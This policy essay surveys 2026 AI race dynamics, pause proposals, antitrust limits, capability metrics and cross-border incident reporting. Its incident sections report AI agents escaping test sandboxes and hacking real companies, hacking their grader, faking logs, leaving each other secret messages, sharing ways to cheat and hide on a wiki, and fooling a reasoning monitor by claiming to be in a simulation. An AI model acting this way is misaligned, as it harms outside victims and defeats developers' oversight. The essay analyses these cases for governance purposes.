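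Chip controls can widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, but they don't affect the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They may also increase hostility between the American and Chinese governments.

The finding about information concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not necessarily a reason to keep evaluators out of companies. Knowledge of a rival's precautions is different, because restraint between competitors depends on each being able to detect cheating by the others. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is keeping its safeguards without revealing how good its next model is. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar purpose, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a phrase METR quotes.

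None of the arrangements reduces the number of teams, and open-weight models may increase it, because a new developer can start from a model only months behind the best. The arrangements also have little effect on μ, the importance of skill and resources relative to corner-cutting, which depends mainly on the technology. When μ is high, every team can be careful without losing much of its chance of winning.

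### What the model leaves out

In the model there is one race and one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice several companies release a new model every few months and earn money from it even when a competitor's is better. A company therefore loses much less by coming second than it would in a race for a single prize, which should make it more willing to test. But a company that loses the race can still cause harm.

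The model also counts only the teams' interests and leaves out people outside the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every team the same payoff of zero in a disaster, which implies that the disaster hurts them all equally. The paper adds a windfall clause to the model, under which a winner would share part of any extraordinary profits. Sharing makes it less important who wins, so it has much the same effect as reducing enmity.

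In newer models, firms can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises as safety research advances, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm moves further above it. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

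In one modeled form of cooperation, evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race once they are too far beyond it. Waiting for clear proof of danger could therefore mean waiting until neither firm would stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds, in its survey of such models, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This conflicts with the 2013 result, in which ignorance was safest. The likely reason is that a firm in a repeated game has to notice when its partner speeds up, whereas teams in the older model choose only once.

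*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that making the catastrophe worse does not make either side more cautious. Each side compares moving first with letting the other move first, and suffers the same catastrophe whoever triggers it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. This holds only if each side believes the other will go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the harm becomes a reason for caution again.

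### Competing on safety

These models give little weight to the possibility that a company can win by being careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this happens often, and that the idea was part of the reason for founding Anthropic, which Amodei heads. He calls it a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

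Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but some of the record supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic did. This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the other companies' decisions, since they were also under pressure from governments and the public.

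Competition probably rewards the kinds of safety that customers can see. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because most of that benefit goes to other people. Amodei says that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

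Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners and could make cooperation harder, whether or not a race was under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related case that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence if the losses from a race are large enough for each of them.

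Scepticism that AI development is a race is more convincing about governments than about companies. China has bought fewer American chips than Washington would sell it, which would be surprising if it were trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. But the heads of the leading American developers say they are in a race and have asked for help in slowing it.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

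The best public measurement of how fast a frontier developer is progressing comes from METR's work at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

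METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

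The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because either the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

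Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the earlier rate, is well within METR's range. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

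METR's finding is about speed, whereas the race model predicts carelessness, so the finding does not show that competition makes companies less safe. Even without rivals, Anthropic might have moved this fast because its tools had improved. A better test would be whether developers spend less time testing models before release as competition increases.

The evidence on testing time is thin. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The report relied on people's accounts, and nobody seems to have published consistent data on testing times over the years for the main developers.

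Events in 2026 do not show a steady decline in caution. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra, while both companies were competing hard. OpenAI then released Astra within days of concluding that the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. But even if testing periods stayed the same length, they would become less adequate as development sped up, because at twice the pace a month of testing has to cover twice as much new capability.

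### Rivals ask for limits

During 2026, several competitors asked for help in slowing down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Three months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause alone.

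On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

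The letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter was easy to sign because it didn't require anyone to slow down. It was still useful, because a company that wants to pause in an emergency will need a way to check what its rivals are doing, and the tools for this take time to build.

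In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and that the agents in OpenAI's incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

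His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and committed to it at once. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal.

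The US government's response was much weaker than Amodei's second step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei credits the accord with encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluation, but it does not ask companies to slow down.

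On 30 November two more detailed proposals appeared. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer could complete at most four to six such steps a year, even if the rest of the work took no time. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

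The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change as safety research improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but disagreed with OpenAI about how to measure progress.

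### When a pause is a cartel

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

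Safety might not be a defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Individual states can also sue, whatever the federal government decides.

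The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies design it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract between the companies carries the greatest risk. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

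A voluntary pause carries the least legal risk but is also the least likely to last, because the features that would make it last, such as firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties for leaving, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need in an antitrust case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams as the most practical way to reduce their number, but competition authorities would have good reason to block a merger between two of the three leading developers.

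The simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a given threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November plan would work this way. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Neither step would protect companies everywhere, because the European Union has its own ban on agreements that limit production or technical development.

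Some supporters of antitrust law distrust the AI industry's request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to discuss when to release models could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

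### What to measure

An agreed limit also needs a measure of the thing it limits. OpenAI, through its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. The measure takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, so a regulator could follow it over time without designing new tests for each model.

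Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), published Anthropic's figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This could make models more dangerous, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat on the task. The agents in OpenAI's incident tried to hack the program that graded them.

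Kaplan thinks perplexity is also easy to manipulate. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could train its model to predict the test text slightly worse. Keeping the text secret would make this harder, but then companies would have to trust whoever chose it.

Other measures also have problems. Even with internal data and 11 weeks, METR produced estimates of Anthropic's acceleration that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times the historical rate, Anthropic could be well within the limit or far over it, depending on the analysis. The length of Amodei's 60-day waiting period is easy to check, but the period begins only when a model is "much stronger" than the last, so a company could avoid it by making many small improvements.

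Combining several measures would probably work better than using any single one, with an evaluator inside the company to judge whether the company was exploiting gaps between them. That would make the rule less predictable. Lorica points out that regulators would first have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a definition based on AI involvement would cover nearly everything the company does.

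### Who gains from a speed limit

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Trump adviser David Sacks used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Bolt's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) had already warned in September that regulation could entrench the largest companies.

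Fixed compliance costs could put small developers at a disadvantage. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50% for one that takes in $100 million. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem, as long as the exemption ended before a small developer could build a dangerous model.

A speed limit could also freeze the current ranking while Anthropic is ahead. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Yet a limit that applies only at the frontier would hurt the leader most, because followers could keep catching up until they reached the limit. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, and few companies have more reason to fear that than Anthropic, which had to withdraw its newest models in June. The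 charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against expensive requirements for every developer than against a limit on the fastest one.

The critics also disagree sharply about regulation. Sacks and Bolt fear too much of it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and concludes that society should stop entrusting people like Amodei with so much power. On that view, Amodei's self-interest is a reason for public authorities to write the rules themselves.

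A rule that protected the leader's position would reduce competition, but under the race model it could also let the leader take more safety precautions without falling behind. Competition authorities and safety regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about such a rule and both be right.

### How much caution a lead can buy

The same logic underlies the argument that the United States should slow down only as far as its lead over China allows. If the leading country is far enough ahead, it can give up some of its lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the American lead, and supports export controls partly for that reason.

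Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this lead is much too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and neither has much direct evidence about how long the research will take.

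Faster progress also shortens a lead if rivals speed up too. Suppose the closest rival would need four months to reach the leader's current level. If AI doubles the rival's pace, it needs only two months, and a 60-day waiting period would use up the whole lead. If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows and it has more room for caution. METR measured the acceleration only at Anthropic, so its assessment does not show whether rivals are speeding up too, but Amodei thinks AI has begun to speed up research across the industry.

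A leader may not use its advantage for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes developers less willing to hold back a model that is more capable than they can safely manage. Much safety research measures risk, and the measurements are of little use to a developer that will go ahead whatever they show. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between states encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. It also predicts that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

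## What happens when an AI incident or a released model crosses borders

Competition between developers can also harm outsiders. In 2026, American companies disclosed a series of incidents in which models escaped their tests and entered the systems of real organisations, including at least one abroad. Someone has to detect such an incident, decide whether it is serious enough to report, notify the people affected, trace the source and provide a remedy. California and the European Union have laws covering some of these steps, but those laws do little for victims elsewhere.

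### Detection

In June and July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to KQED, Hugging Face on its own detected the intruder and shut it out, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed an intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months earlier.

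| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents at Hugging Face** | June–July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| **OpenAI agents on a German wiki** | From May | Outside researchers | 4 September |
| **Anthropic models at three organisations** | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| **An earlier Anthropic model, fourth incident** | January | Anthropic | September |
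| **A Meta model at one company** | Not announced | Meta | Early August |
| **Google models at three companies** | May | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | September |

No regulator discovered any of these incidents, though the German one went on for months on a public website. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a wiki for programmers. The agents had used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the researchers published their findings.

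The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all involved the same security contractor, Irregular, and in each a misconfigured test left the model connected to the internet. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Meta's account. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its incident about four months after the event, once The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Problems at one supplier can therefore affect three of the largest developers at once. The incident laws apply to developers, so they do not oblige a contractor that discovers a fault to warn its other clients.

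Searching old records is not a very reliable way to find incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident in August, while assembling files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, according to its September assessment. Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen did well, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

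Governments that test models can cause incidents too. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. One had invented online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. It said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

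### Classification

A developer that knows about an incident has to work out whether the law requires a report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Harm from a catastrophic risk must be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

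The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which is arguably deception. The law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

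On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, a research group that works on controlling AI, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish, but the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met. A developer may therefore need a full investigation to learn whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce that information.

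From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines these incidents in the same words as California's law, and so does a new Illinois law. If New York's law had been in force in July, the shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for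 serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The German wiki incident fits neither category well, because nobody has shown theft or measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report about it anyway, though the Commission would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report in another case, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

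The duty to report also leaves out models still in the laboratory, because it begins when a company places a model on the EU market and the Act exempts research. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. But the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI released to the public in July, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

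A lower threshold can work when a report has no legal consequences. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that classifies news reports about AI. It counted GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files and databases as an AI incident, on the grounds that the model had directly harmed users and their businesses (OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026)). The monitor helps researchers count incidents, but it covers only what somebody has already published.

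Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself wants SB 53 broadened to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass a third party's security. This requirement would cover most of the 2026 cases and would also bind OpenAI's competitors, several of which had incidents of their own.

### Notice

If an incident meets the definition, the developer reports it to a public authority. None of the three laws below requires the developer to tell the victim.

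| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury may be imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code adds fixed deadlines |
| **Who receives the report** | The state's emergency office | State authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
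| **Duty to tell a foreign victim** | None | None | None |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CalMatters (2025) describes California's deadlines and fines, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's, where the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In both states, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that discovered an April intrusion on 24 July would have until 8 August to report it in California, nearly four months after the intrusion.

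Officials may not learn much from the reports. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and that some restrict states from sharing what companies report about their internal use of models. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office will send the legislature and governor an anonymised report once a year. A foreign government that relied on this annual report might learn of an attack on one of its own companies a year late, without the names of the developer or the victim.

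Companies told some authorities more than the law clearly required. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to senior Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public. The Commission was due to gain its power to fine developers on 2 August, which gave both companies a good reason to be open with it. They have less reason to be open with governments that cannot fine them.

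After judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, the EU AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Among other things, it asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the plans said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though some lawyers doubt this.

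### Attribution

A victim can often tell that somebody has broken in but not who it was. The harmoniousdiscourse blog post *The Courtesy Regime* points out that Hugging Face concluded its intruder was an autonomous agent but did not know which model was driving it. Hugging Face found out five days after its announcement, when OpenAI came forward.

The researchers who found the German wiki had to rely on circumstantial evidence. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. Without that confirmation, a careful government could not have been sure, because anyone can choose a misleading name or rent a Microsoft server.

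Investigators also have to establish why an incident happened, and the first answer may be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of an exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

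This affects who is liable. The developer would probably bear most of the liability if the model behaved recklessly, but the contractor might share it if the test was badly configured. Yet the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A foreign victim would have no right to either kind of inquiry.

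### Remedy

The most direct remedy in 2026 came from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in July that it was helping the organisations it had reached to deal with the consequences, although no AI law required it to do so.

On 29 September, a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a rule, in effect since January, that stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The state of California also sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the case appeared to single it out (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face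 attack by its AI agents*).

The rule on autonomous harm removes one defense, but it does not make a developer liable for everything its model does. The law group still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission", which will be difficult if OpenAI did not know where its agents had gone. The EU's fines would not compensate victims either, because the money goes to the public budget.

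### A victim in a country with no AI law

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model enters the systems of a freight company in a country with no AI law. The model deletes shipping records, and the company loses $2 million. Nobody is hurt. The developer doesn't discover the incident until six weeks later.

California's definition applies wherever the harm occurs, but the $2 million loss is far below its $1 billion threshold, so the developer would have to report the incident only if the model had deceived it in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. The same would be true in New York. In the EU, the loss might count as serious harm to property, but the model is not on the market there, and a report would go to Brussels anyway. The EU can share confidential information with a non-EU country only if the two have agreed on how to protect it. The incident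 channel between Washington and Beijing covers only those two governments. None of these arrangements requires the developer or any government to tell the freight company.

If the model had instead disabled a hospital's systems and three patients had died, the incident would count as a loss of control that led to death. The developer would have to report it to California within 15 days and, from January, to New York within 72 hours. Officials in both states could then know the cause of the deaths even if the hospital's own government did not.

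The freight company has some ordinary legal rights. Its country probably has laws against hacking, but if the developer has no property there, the company would need an American court to enforce a judgment. It could also sue in California, whose computer crime law lets the owner of a damaged system claim compensation. In either country, though, it has to know whom to sue, and if nobody traces the intrusion, only the developer can easily reveal who was responsible.

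### What the nuclear convention adds

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may affect another country's safety, even if nobody has died. The duty to warn falls on the government even if a private company runs the reactor. After the first warning, the government must send information that helps the affected states limit the harm, and it must answer their questions promptly. Each party names a contact point in advance.

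An equivalent for AI would require the developer to tell its own government, and that government to tell the other country. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks before the story broke on 4 September. With both duties in force, Germany would probably have heard from Washington in August rather than from the press in September.

The nuclear convention has weaknesses that an AI version would share. It does not define how much radiation matters to another state, it sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it makes reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. It works tolerably well partly because a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to detect the radiation within days, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, and so gains little by keeping quiet. With an AI intrusion, investigators may never trace the source. Governments would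 therefore be more tempted to keep quiet, and an AI convention would need penalties or inspections more than the nuclear one does.

It would also need a narrower trigger, because attempted intrusions are far more common than serious reactor accidents. A workable trigger might be a developer's own model entering an outside system without permission during training, testing or internal use. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and a full account later if reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident. This approach would also suit foreign victims.

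Much of this could be done without a treaty. The US Congress or a state legislature could require developers to notify any organisation, in any country, whose systems their models have entered. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations within four days of starting its search and took longer to reach the third, so the requirement seems reasonable. It would not bind a Chinese developer, but it would cover the companies behind every incident in the table.

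### Models that nobody can recall

In all these cases the developer had a record of what its model did and could switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such record and no way to switch the model off. For such a model, an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June could at most stop new downloads from official sites.

Incident reporting fails in much the same way. The state reporting laws apply to developers, but a developer cannot see what other people do with its model on their own computers. Investigators may identify the model without learning who used it. California's rule on autonomous harm also covers people who modify or use a system, but this helps only if the victim can find them and bring them before a court.

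How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

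Raschka used general benchmark scores, whereas Epoch looked only at cyber skills, so the estimates do not conflict. Epoch's is more useful for judging the risk of attacks. If an open-weight model took six or seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, anyone could download a model with the same hacking ability by October or November. This estimate is rough because a gap in average scores may not hold for the particular skills that worried Anthropic. But it suggests that holding back a closed model, as in Project Glasswing, gives defenders months to repair their software.

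The same calculation applies to release controls. If Washington delays an American model for 30 days, defenders get an extra month to prepare for attackers who would use that model, but no extra time to prepare for a Chinese open-weight model that reaches the same level, because the delay doesn't affect its release.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are helping to spread Chinese open-weight models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take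 years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

A company that uses a Chinese model may come to depend on it, or the model may contain a hidden flaw that its developer or somebody else could exploit. Keeping such models out of power stations and government contracts is a sensible precaution against both problems. A separate risk is that the company's data goes to China, but a company can avoid this by running the model on its own servers, so a general ban would be harder to justify.

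The other risk is that a criminal anywhere downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and uses it for attacks. Restrictions on federal contractors don't address this risk. A policy that reduces dependence on China through better American open models could increase the number of powerful models that nobody controls. That could make the risk worse, since criminals could download those models as well, and Ergo is already further behind than Kimi.

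### Access and research against misuse

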